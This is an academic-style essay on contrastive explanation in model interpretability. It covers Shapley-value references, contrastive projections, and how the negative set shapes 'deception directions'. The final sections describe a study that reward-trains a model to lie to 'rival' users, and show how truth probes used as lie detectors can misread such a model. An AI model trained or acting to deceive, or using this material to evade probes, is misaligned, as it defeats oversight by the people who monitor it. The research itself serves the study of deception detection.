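Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. Players join a team one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the team's winnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining. In a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Most models cannot run if a feature such as income is left blank, so features that have not yet joined take their values from a reference, which could be another applicant.

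Suppose a lender's model gives 20 points for a steady job, 20 for low debts and another 40 for having both. Maria has neither and scores 0, while an accepted applicant has both and scores 80. If we start from the accepted applicant and change the job status to match Maria's, the score falls by 60. Changing the debts to match hers then lowers it by another 20. In the opposite order, the debts account for 60 and the job for 20. Averaged over the two orders, the change is −40 for each feature.

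We now compare Maria with a typical applicant, who has a steady job but heavy debts and scores 20. Her debts are the same as his, so replacing them with his changes nothing, and the job accounts for the whole difference in their scores.

| Reference | Reference score | Job | Debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicant | 80 | −40 | −40 |
| Typical applicant | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Half accepted, half typical | 50 | −30 | −20 |

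The model and Maria's application are the same in every row, but her debts explain half of the shortfall in the first row and none of it in the second. Lipton's difference condition excludes them in the second row, just as it excludes Smith's syphilis when Jones is also infected.

The last row uses a result from Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019). They proved that the attribution against a set of references is the average of the attributions against each member. They also showed that several existing methods differ only in the references they use. One of their examples is a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are men who can lift heavy objects. They explain its recommendation of an applicant who has both features, which the model treats alike. KernelSHAP, a version of the SHAP algorithm, takes its references from the pool of applicants, 90% of whom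 are men in this example. It attributes 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because being male seldom distinguishes the applicant from the others. Another method, IME, gives equal weight to all combinations of features and attributes 0.375 to each feature.

This variety was awkward because researchers often justified the Shapley value by a theorem that it is the only way to divide a game's winnings that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as giving equal credit to players who always contribute equally. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers had built many different games from the same model, with very different results, and argued that this made the uniqueness result meaningless. The theorem guarantees a single answer only for a given game, and the reference is part of what defines the game. The method they proposed,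 Baseline Shapley, takes the reference as an explicit input.

### Choosing the reference

Earlier methods often looked for a neutral reference, such as an all-black image for a model that classifies pictures. Tables of data rarely have an equivalent, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution. Merrick and Taly gave up looking for a neutral reference and wanted the reference to be "a first-class argument" of the method, meaning an input that the person asking for the explanation chooses deliberately. If a student asks why an automatic grader gave her essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the essays.

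They tried this on a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. When the reference was all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants, who averaged 0.05, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The change of reference added 0.09 to the gap to be explained, and these features account for 0.07 of that. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the new foil added reasons but did not change the main one.

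Averaging over many references can also hide a strong effect. Another of Merrick and Taly's models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour at nine in the evening. Averaged over the whole dataset, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals to this prediction, although it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. The time of day added 140 rentals compared with one group of references, whose average prediction was 28, and subtracted 247 compared with another, whose average prediction was 375. These contributions largely cancelled out in the overall average.

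In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) objected to the usual foil. SHAP explains why the model made this prediction rather than its average prediction, but the model may never predict that average. In the loan example, the mixed reference scores 50, but the lender's model can only give 0, 20 or 80, so nobody who understood the model would expect an applicant to score 50. On Khalifa's account, an outcome that nobody could reasonably expect is not a proper foil.

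Kumar and colleagues also doubt that choosing a more desirable foil makes an attribution usable as advice. Maria's debts received an attribution of −40 when she was compared with the accepted applicant, but paying them off would raise her score by only 20, because she would still have no steady job. The 40 is the average of this effect and the larger effect that paying them off would have if she had a steady job.

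Research on attribution has since accepted much of this criticism. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the methods and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They list the reference among five choices that determine what an attribution means, summarise it as "Compared to what?", and include a checklist for reporting such assumptions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the set of references as part of the quantity being estimated. On this view, two attributions that use different reference populations can both be correct, because they estimate different quantities.

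Random variation is a separate problem. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same denied loan, the three leading reasons were entirely different from those in the first run. They meant to ask the same question both times, but each run used a small random sample of references. They attribute only part of such variation to the references, since the algorithm also samples combinations of features at random.

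A measure of an attribution's quality may not help with choosing the reference. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains the predictions of models that simulate physical systems, and compares two references, which set missing values to zero or to the sample's average. The choice made no meaningful difference to a standard measure of how faithfully the attributions reflect the model. But for one simulation of fluid flow, the two attributions were very different, as one would expect if each is faithful to its own comparison.

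According to *RelShap* (2026), drawing the references from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. Heavily skewed or manipulated references, however, can distort the result substantially. Replacing some ordinary applicants with similar ones leaves the comparison much the same, but replacing them with accepted applicants changes it.

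Some designers let the user choose the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by having the user ask why the program did one thing instead of another. The contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow as the full explanations got longer.

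### Projecting onto the difference between two answers

The foils in these loan examples are other applicants. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) instead uses another answer the model could have given about the same input. If a model reads a biography and classifies its subject as a dentist, one can ask why it chose dentist rather than accountant, or rather than surgeon. A mention of medicine in the biography may help answer the first question but not the second.

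Their method works on the model's internal representation of the text. The model encodes the text as a vector h, and its last layer has a vector w for each possible answer. The score for an answer is the product of w and h, calculated in the same way as a score on a difference-of-means direction. To contrast a fact with a foil, one subtracts their vectors:

u = w(fact) − w(foil).

The product of u and h is the fact's score minus the foil's, so it is positive exactly when the model prefers the fact. Any part of h that is perpendicular to u adds the same amount to both scores and cannot affect the choice between them. The method therefore discards that part and keeps the projection of h onto u:

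contrastive part of h = [(u · h) / (u · u)] u.

Suppose the first entry of h measures medical vocabulary and the second measures references to teeth. Let h be (3, 1), and let the vectors for dentist, surgeon and accountant be (2, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Dentist scores 8 and surgeon scores 6. Subtracting surgeon's vector from dentist's gives u = (0, 2), and projecting h onto u gives (0, 1), which removes the medical vocabulary. Dentist now scores 2 and surgeon 0, so the difference between them is still 2. With accountant as the foil, u is (2, 2), and medical vocabulary contributes to the difference in scores.

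Jacovi and colleagues used the projection to find out which features of a text matter for which contrasts. They removed a feature from the text or from h, applied the projection, and measured how much the probability of the fact fell, counting only the fact and the foil:

effect = p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] before the change − the same ratio after it.

One experiment used a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Such models tend to choose entailment when all the content words in the second sentence also appear in the first. Jacovi and colleagues removed information about this overlap from h in cases where the model had predicted entailment. The effect was 0.433 with neutral as the foil, but only 0.006 with contradiction. Overlap therefore helps explain why the model chose entailment rather than neutral,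 but not why it chose entailment rather than contradiction. This fits the model's predictions, since it still predicted contradiction 29% of the time when the words overlapped, but neutral only 6% of the time.

In another experiment, they removed information about gender from a model that identifies people's professions from their biographies. The largest effect, 0.804, was on predicting paralegal rather than attorney. These are similar jobs, but 9% of the paralegals in the dataset were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The next largest, 0.225, was on predicting professor rather than teacher.

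To check the method, they trained models on sentences with an added word that distinguished one answer from the other two. The method correctly identified when this word mattered in 96% to 98% of test cases. A near-zero effect is harder to interpret. They removed overlap and gender by deleting their linear traces from h, so a small effect shows only that the last layer did not use that information, though earlier layers may have.

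Changing the foil does not always change the answer much. Some datasets contain cues that let a model guess the relation between two sentences from the second one alone. On one such dataset, removing these cues had a similar effect on the choice of entailment whether the foil was contradiction (0.505) or neutral (0.463).

The vector u, like a difference-of-means direction, comes from subtracting one vector from another. But u is computed from the model's weights, and by construction it is the direction the last layer uses to choose between two answers. Its foil is an alternative output for the same input. In a difference of means, the foil is a set of other inputs, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that the model uses the resulting direction.

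### Questions about one case or two

In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Tim Miller defines two types of question that correspond to these two types of foil and roughly match Gijsbers's distinction between contrast classes and contrasts of parallels. A counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", compares what happened in one case with a hypothetical alternative. A bi-factual question, "why P but Q?", compares two actual cases, such as Smith and Jones. Miller calls Q a foil in the first type and a surrogate in the second.

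Miller adapts Lipton's difference condition to structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and the equations that determine their values. An answer to either type of question pairs causes of P with the corresponding causes of Q, leaving out everything they have in common. For a bi-factual question, the causes of Q are those that operated in the second case. For a counterfactual question, the explainer has to work out what could have produced Q in the first case.

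His example is a program that classifies pictures of small animals by their features. It identifies a bee by its six legs, five compound eyes, stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. If someone asks why the program classified a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the answer is that the picture shows a stinger and four wings. If someone asks why it classified this picture as a bee and another as a fly, the answer is the same, and one can find it by comparing the two pictures.

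The answers agree because the program recognises only one combination of features as a fly. If it also accepted wingless flies, the counterfactual question would have more than one good answer, since the picture could have shown either kind, and the answer to the bi-factual question would depend on which fly was in the second picture.

Jacovi and colleagues ask counterfactual questions, whereas a difference of means addresses a bi-factual question because it compares inputs the model has actually processed. Merrick and Taly's comparison with accepted borrowers is harder to classify, because the borrowers are actual cases but the calculation also uses mixtures of two people's features. Kumar and colleagues object that such mixtures may be impossible. For example, if one feature is the product of two others, replacing it alone produces a combination that could never occur, yet the model's response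 to that combination still affects the attribution.

Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although people wanted answers to them. He cites a study in which some doctors using an AI diagnostic system in intensive care asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is a more recent example of comparing two cases. It explains reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It compares a target response with a foil response and grades each explanation from 0 to 2 on how well the explanation separates them. An explanation loses a point if it mentions a property of the target that the foil shares.

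## The argument that the negative set fixes what a direction explains

A difference-of-means direction compares two sets of cases that a model has actually processed. Like the comparison of Smith with Jones, it has a foil whether or not anyone names it. The argument that this foil limits what the direction can explain has four premises:

1. The direction depends on the negative set as well as the positive set.
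2. Features that the two sets share on average cancel in the subtraction. Features that differ on average remain, whether or not the researcher wanted them.
3. A quantity that records only what separates P from Q can explain at most why P rather than Q.
4. What separates P from one foil need not separate it from another.

If all four premises are true, a "deception direction" explains at most the contrast between its deceptive cases and the specific cases in its negative set. Replacing the negative set changes which contrast the direction can explain, even if researchers keep the same name for it.

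The first two premises come from interpretability. Im and Li's theorem implies the first, and *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) comes close to stating the second. It says that the subtraction isolates the target concept if the two sets differ only in that concept. But in practice the sets also differ in length, syntax, answer format and framing, and the direction may encode these differences instead.

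The other two premises come from philosophy. The third extends Lipton's difference condition from causes to vectors, and the fourth is the observation about changing foils that led philosophers to contrastive explanation.

No published paper appears to make the whole argument, though two works come close. Jacovi and colleagues apply Lipton's ideas to a direction inside a model, but they compute the direction from the model's output weights, so it has no negative set. *who else is steering*, a LessWrong post, asks whether a steering experiment would give the same result with a different contrast set, but does not connect this to the philosophy of explanation.

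The argument applies to much existing work. Sadeghi and Becker point out that, apart from its length, the difference of means is both the vector used in contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, and the refusal direction.

### What the subtraction removes and what it leaves

Suppose that an activation is the sum of a fixed baseline and several features, each of which contributes its own vector, multiplied by how much of the feature is present. The baseline is the same in both sets and cancels. What remains is

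d = sum over features of [(average amount in P) − (average amount in Q)] × (feature's vector).

If 80% of the prompts in each set are about geography, the geography vector cancels out of d. If the share is 80% in P and 50% in Q, d keeps 0.3 times the geography vector. Chance differences between the sets also leave a remainder, which shrinks as the sets grow.

A feature that cancels may still be essential to the behaviour. A model cannot lie about the capital of Australia unless it has some information about the right answer, but it needs the same information to answer honestly. If the negative set consists of honest answers to the same questions, this information cancels.

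The direction may keep a feature the researcher would rather have removed. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) computed an "unsafe" direction by contrasting the most harmful exchanges in a dataset with safe ones. It then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned components, on the differences between individual activations. Some of the components concerned rejecting requests, which one would not expect in an unsafe direction. Removing them from the direction changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

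Even a carefully controlled change can alter two features together. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment on how models explain their answers. The researchers switched a stated expert opinion from one option to another while keeping the model's answer fixed. This changed both which option the expert favoured and whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

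Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, offer a partial check. They study pairs such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green". Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes what the sentences have in common and leaves what separates them. If the sentences differ in only one feature, these differences should all lie along a single line. Schouten and Bloem use this idea to examine contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that looks for a truth direction without truth labels. Its average accuracy was 99% on statements about cities but only 54% on a dataset about whether one text entails another. They conclude that the method is unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single contrastive feature.

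The check can detect features that vary independently from pair to pair. But if every positive example is both false and intended to mislead, and every negative example is neither, all the differences lie along one line even though two features have changed. Averaging tends to cancel features that change in opposite directions in different pairs, but these two always change in the same direction, so it preserves both.

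### Replacing one foil with another

The effect of changing the negative set is easy to calculate. Write μ(P) for the mean activation over P, and let Q1 and Q2 be two negative sets. Then

d(P, Q1) = μ(P) − μ(Q1)

d(P, Q2) = μ(P) − μ(Q2).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

d(P, Q1) − d(P, Q2) = μ(Q2) − μ(Q1).

The positive set P cancels, so changing the foil moves the direction by the difference between the foils' means. A researcher with two candidate negative sets can therefore calculate the shift before collecting any deceptive responses. The shift is also a difference-of-means direction, with Q2 as the positive set and Q1 as the negative one. For example, if Q1 consists of honest answers and Q2 of honest mistakes, the shift is an "honest mistake" direction.

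The identity is ordinary vector arithmetic and requires no assumptions about features. But it is exact only for differences of means, because a trained probe's direction also depends on how widely the examples in each set are scattered. Likewise, if Q stays the same and P changes, the direction moves by the difference between the means of the two positive sets, so the foil is only half of what fixes a direction.

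Two negative sets with the same mean give the same direction, even if they contain different examples. If a negative set contains equal numbers of honest answers and honest mistakes, the direction is the average of the directions the two foils would give separately, much as Merrick and Taly's attribution against several references is an average.

Some researchers use a foil meant to be neutral. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines an image recognition method that contrasts examples of a concept with random examples from the training data. The method's inventors also suggested using a contrary concept as the foil. By the identity, two random samples give directions that differ only by the gap between the samples' means, which shrinks as the samples grow.

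The LessWrong post concerns a similar choice in experiments on whether models can notice a concept that researchers have injected into their activations. Researchers compute the vector for a word by taking the activation after the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average activation for a set of other words, such as 100 baseline words. A commenter wondered whether different contrast sets would become more alike as they grew. They would if researchers drew them at random from the same vocabulary, but a random foil is neutral only relative to the population it comes from. A large set of concrete nouns and a large set of abstract nouns would have different averages, and adding more words of each kind would not close the gap.

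### One set of lies against four foils

A constructed example shows how much can depend on the foil. The numbers are invented and do not come from any model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reviews what philosophers mean by deception and lying. On a standard view, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief. To lie is to make a false statement that one does not believe. People can also say false things without lying, for example by making a mistake, telling a joke or writing fiction. This suggests three features that an experiment might confuse: making a false statement, intending to mislead, and speaking within a fictional frame. Researchers usually produce deceptive responses by instructing the model to deceive, so being under such an instruction is a fourth.

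Suppose that these four features lie along perpendicular directions, and that each has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. An instructed lie is then (1, 1, 1, 0), where the entries stand for false statement, intent to mislead, instruction to deceive, and fictional frame, in that order. The positive set consists of instructed lies, and the table compares four possible negative sets. Its last two columns show how each direction scores two new cases, a spontaneous lie (1, 1, 0, 0) and a truthful answer given despite an instruction to deceive (0, 0, 1, 0).

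| Foil | Features of the foil | Direction | Score of spontaneous lie | Score of truthful answer under instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest answers | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| B: honest mistakes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C: requested fiction | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| D: truthful answers despite an instruction to deceive | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

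A researcher could call any of these "the deception direction". The lies are the same for each, but the cosine similarity is 0.82 between A and B, 0.67 between A and C, 0.50 between B and D, and 0.41 between C and D.

When the foil is honest mistakes, falsehood cancels because mistakes and lies are both false. The direction then contains intent and instruction in equal parts. A spontaneous lie has the intent without the instruction, and the truthful answer has the instruction without the intent, so both score 1 and a detector based on this direction cannot separate them. With foil D, the instruction cancels instead, and the detector separates the two cases easily.

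Which foil is better, though, depends on which cases the detector has to distinguish. Foil D's direction contains falsehood, so an honest mistake scores 1 on it, the same as a true statement that the speaker intends to be misleading, (0, 1, 0, 0). On foil B's direction, these two cases score 0 and 1, as they should for a detector of intent.

The direction from foil C also has −1 for the fictional frame, because the foil is fiction and none of the lies in the positive set is. Adding this direction to a model's activations would push the model away from fiction as well as towards deception.

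### Isolating intent

None of the four directions isolates the intent to mislead. Isolating it with instructed lies as the positive set requires the foil (1, 0, 1, 0), a false statement made under an instruction to deceive by a model that isn't trying to mislead anyone.

Such cases could exist. Suppose a model wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia. If told to deceive the user, it might ignore the instruction and answer "Sydney", which would be an honest mistake, or follow the instruction and say "Melbourne". Researchers could look for questions that the model consistently gets wrong without the instruction, then ask them again with it. The usual wrong answers would go into the negative set and different wrong answers into the positive set.

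This design also has problems. A model that usually follows instructions would provide few examples for the negative set. A different wrong answer might be a guess rather than a lie, since the model has poor information on these questions. The positive cases would differ from the negative ones in obedience as well as intent, because the instruction in this experiment requires the model to mislead the user.

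Another approach is to construct the missing foil by arithmetic. Adding the means of foils B and D and subtracting the mean of foil A gives

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0).

Subtracting this from the mean of the instructed lies leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), which is intent alone. The calculation works only if the features are additive, meaning that an instruction to deceive has the same effect on the activations of a true statement as on those of a false one. A real model may not meet this condition.

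A researcher could also change the positive set. Spontaneous lies minus honest mistakes is (1, 1, 0, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0), which again leaves only intent. But it is hard to tell which of a model's unprompted false statements are lies. Williams and colleagues note that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense. If models have nothing that works like an intention, there is no intent feature to isolate, and the contrast between "lies" and "mistakes" must reflect something else.

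### How much the foil matters

The example gives every feature the same strength, which makes the choice of foil look especially important. Suppose instead that intent has strength k while the others keep a strength of 1. The direction from honest answers is then (1, k, 1, 0), and the direction from honest mistakes is (0, k, 1, 0). The cosine similarity between them is

√[(k² + 1) / (k² + 2)],

which is 0.82 for k = 1, 0.95 for k = 3 and 0.98 for k = 5. The tie between the spontaneous lie and the truthful answer under instruction disappears too. On the direction from honest mistakes, the lie scores k², or 9 and 25 for the two larger values, while the truthful answer still scores 1. A strong enough intent feature would make the two directions nearly interchangeable.

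The problem gets worse if intent is weak. With k = 0.5, the spontaneous lie scores 0.25, and the detector ranks the truthful answer above it.

The same point holds without any assumption about features. Changing the foil shifts the direction, and the length of that shift relative to the original direction limits how far the direction can turn. If the shift is a tenth as long as the original direction, the two directions differ by at most about 6 degrees, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. If it is half as long, they can differ by up to 30 degrees, where the cosine similarity is 0.87. A shift along the original direction doesn't turn it at all. Foil-dependence is therefore a matter of degree. Premise 4 is only the claim that changing the foil can change what separates it from P, and researchers have to measure the size of that change in a particular model.

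Wang and colleagues provide one such measurement, though for words rather than behaviours. They ask a model to guess a word from clues. The clues might be money, finance, teller and account for "bank", and money, finance, bonds and reserve for "treasury". Subtracting the average activation for the "treasury" prompts from the average for the "bank" prompts gives a vector that steers the model from "treasury" to "bank". The researchers discard any pair whose clue lists differ in length by more than two tokens, so that the vector does not reflect length.

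Vectors to the same target from five different starting words had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4. The clues for the target also changed with each starting word, so this isn't purely an effect of the foil. With a fixed positive set, one should expect a moderate similarity when two foils are as different from each other as each is from the target. If the three average activations are equally far apart, the two directions are sides of an equilateral triangle and have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

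The choice of foil, here the starting word, also affected steering. The vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked reliably on sentences that the model would otherwise have completed with "treasury". On sentences that would have ended in "lender" or "branch", the output drifted to some other related word. Averaging the vectors from five starting words raised the average steering score from 1.28 to 1.46 out of 2 on sentences that already suggested the target word. The combined vector also carried over in part to starting words that Wang and colleagues had left out of the average, scoring 0.59 on these compared with 0.23 on unrelated sentences.

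### From a difference to an explanation

Premise 3 does not require contrastivism. Someone who thinks "Why did the model lie?" has no hidden foil can still accept that d leaves out part of the answer. Subtracting the means removes whatever the lies share with the negative set, and some of that, such as the model's information about the truth, may be needed to explain why the lie occurred at all.

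The premise is too strong, however, if it means that a cause found through one contrast can explain only that contrast. We may identify a drought by comparing this year's famine with last year's harvest. The same drought can help explain why there is a famine here rather than in a country with plenty of rain. Similarly, the feature behind a direction may be real however the researcher found it, and it may help explain many contrasts, including some the researcher never considered. Showing that it explains those other contrasts takes further evidence. The premise holds if we take it as a limit on what the subtraction can establish by itself.

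One may also doubt that a direction explains anything. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation of a neural network to identify the causal steps by which the network produces its output, rather than features that merely correlate with its behaviour. A difference between two averages is a statistical description of the activations, so it does not meet this standard. Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction between mechanistic models and descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal structure. Whether a direction can serve as an explanation depends on what it is meant to explain, and people who talk about "the deception direction" may mean it to explain any of three things.

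One thing a direction might explain is the model's output, such as its answering "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". The direction can be part of that explanation if the later layers use it to produce the answer. *Contrastive Explanation* sets out an account by the philosopher Hesslow that gives two conditions for this. The contrast cases would have shown the effect if the cause had been present in them, and the case at hand would not have shown it if the cause had been absent. A researcher can test the first condition by adding d to the activations of negative cases and the second by removing it from those of positive cases. Passing both tests would not show that every part of d matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, to a linear approximation, adding a component that the later layers ignore to a steering vector does not change the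 output.

Another possible explanandum is why activations differ between the positive and negative sets, in which case d is what needs explaining. Hesslow held that we should construe an explanandum as "a *difference* between objects with regard to that property", and d is such a difference, averaged over many cases. An explanation would have to mention the differences between the prompts and what the earlier layers do with them. It would be circular to say that deceptive prompts score highly on d because they contain the deception direction, since d is defined as the average difference between their activations and the others'. Jacovi and colleagues explain a model's choice between two answers, but they set aside questions of this kind, such as why a neuron received a particular activation.

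The third is a type of behaviour. People worried about deceptive models want to know why a model deceives across topics, motives and settings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that explaining a neural network means explaining how it generalises, which is also broader than explaining a single experiment. To explain a type of behaviour, a direction would have to distinguish many kinds of deception from many kinds of alternative, but a single difference of means uses only one collection of deceptive examples and one of alternatives.

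Some experiments on deception do not include any behaviour by the model. In the design that uses 306 true statements, researchers write the statements and present them as the assistant's. *What Would Falsify It?* similarly distinguishes asking a model to explain an answer it chose from asking it to justify one the researchers imposed. These tasks can require different processing, and a model's activations may also differ between reading a prepared statement and deciding what to say. A direction from such an experiment explains a contrast between two ways of processing a text, so researchers need further evidence to connect it with the model's own deception.

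### Paired prompts and separate datasets

How researchers build their two sets affects what kind of foil they have. Some take their positive and negative examples from separate sources. Hiramatsu and colleagues, for instance, contrasted questions and answers about biomedical research with examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They chose Alpaca as a neutral baseline so that the subtraction would cancel ordinary assistant behaviour and leave what is specific to biomedicine.

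Comparing biomedical questions with general instructions addresses a bi-factual question, namely why the activations have one average on the first set and another on the second. The two sets may differ in length, vocabulary and the kind of answer they call for, as well as in subject, and the direction includes all these differences. Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have largely similar histories is a good reason to avoid such comparisons when the aim is to isolate one feature. But if the aim is only to make a model's output more biomedical, the extra differences may do no harm.

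Hiramatsu and colleagues reduce the differences by matching each activation from the positive set with the most similar one in a batch from the negative set, then subtracting the match. This helps remove what belongs to the current word rather than to its context. Re-pairing the examples never changes the average difference, but this procedure can use the same negative activation several times and leave others out. It therefore gives more weight to the negative examples that resemble the positive ones, which changes the foil.

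Paired prompts come closer to a counterfactual question. A researcher might run the same text twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The activations in the second run are the ones the first would have produced if its prompt had contained the other instruction. Lipton's ideal experiment, which compares an instance with itself, was impossible for Smith but is possible with a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a neural network is a deterministic function, and that researchers can observe its inner states exactly and repeat an experiment on it perfectly.

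The comparison is still bi-factual in form, since both runs took place. *Contrastive Explanation* describes a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that includes a contrast between an object at one time and the same object at another. Running one model on two prompts fits this description, except that the model carries nothing over from the first run, so the order makes no difference. The second run is therefore a much better surrogate than another person could be, and it supports a counterfactual about the first. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a counterfactual query about a model as a question about how its output would have differed under an alternative intervention, with all other external factors held fixed. A pair of prompts can answer such a query for activations, provided that the text after the instruction stays the same. If the model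 writes its own response in each run, the two texts soon diverge, and the direction will also reflect any differences in wording and length that do not average out.

Other paired designs keep the question the same and supply two different answers, as in Braun's example of choosing between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Here the foil is the other answer, which matches the counterfactual form "why this answer rather than that one?" But the researcher chose both answers, and the model might have given only one of them itself. The resulting direction shows how the model's activations differ after the two answers, and that difference may not be what led the model to prefer one.

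Even a perfect pair shows only the effect of the researcher's edit. If the two prompts differ in an instruction, the comparison shows what would have happened under the other instruction. It does not directly show what would have happened if the model had received the same instruction but had not intended to mislead. Pairing can remove accidental differences in topic and wording, but it cannot separate two features that the edit always changes together.

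## Contrasts that cannot tell two explanations apart

When two features always change together, more examples of the same kind cannot separate them. Suppose every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could tell the two sets apart by the animal or by the ground, and more such photographs would not show which it uses. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use this well-known example to explain why a probe trained on true and false sentences may track something other than truth.

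Two candidate labels for a direction are aliased when they agree on all the data researchers use to compute it. If every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand, then stating the foil precisely, even by listing every photograph in both sets, does not show whether the direction distinguishes cows from camels or grass from sand.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that makes the overlap between two labels easy to control. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that no letter always stands for the same answer.

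Each trial has a true bit and an answer that the rules prescribe:

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

The truth label and the prescribed-answer label are identical on ally trials. A truth probe trained on those trials has the same training data as a probe for the prescribed answer, so the two probes are the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". Training may still have a single best solution, but the data cannot determine what the resulting score measures.

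On rival trials, a probe that tracks the true bit should rank the trials correctly, while one that tracks the prescribed answer should rank them backwards. This matters because researchers have proposed truth probes as lie detectors. If such a probe scores below chance on a deceptive model, they may conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, but a probe that had tracked the prescribed answer all along would produce the same score.

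### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

To compute the AUROC of a truth probe on rival trials, one pairs each trial whose bit is 1 with each trial whose bit is 0. Let W be the number of pairs in which the bit-1 trial scores higher, L the number in which it scores lower, and T the number of ties, which count as half. Then

AUROC for truth = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T).

Now score the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so the positive and negative cases change places. The scores stay the same, but every win becomes a loss and every loss a win:

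AUROC for the prescribed answer = (L + T/2) / (W + L + T).

The two AUROCs add up to (W + L + T) / (W + L + T) = 1. For example, suppose two bit-1 trials score 2 and 5, and two bit-0 trials score 4 and 7. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs (5 against 4), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

The result follows from the labels, whatever the model does. Jayabahu computed both values at 751 combinations of model configuration and layer, and their sum was always 1, within rounding error, which confirms only that the code works. A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994.

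### Results on rival trials

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play the game by rewarding it for telling allies the truth and for misleading rivals. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. Probes then read its final layer at the last position before the answer. Probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs of the model, which means they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same test activations in all three runs, so the true bit could still be read from those activations.

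In four of the reward-trained models, the two probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59. The better probe is therefore not just the other one with its sign reversed, which would give a similarity of −1.

Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their labels were as aliased as Gemma's, but probes trained only on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on their rival trials. When Jayabahu trained the same Llama model with a different step size and batch size, it learned to mislead rivals on every trial, and the score fell to 0.056. The label a probe follows also depends on the layer. In the models where the final-layer probe ranked rival trials backwards, probes trained on ally trials at some earlier layers ranked them perfectly.

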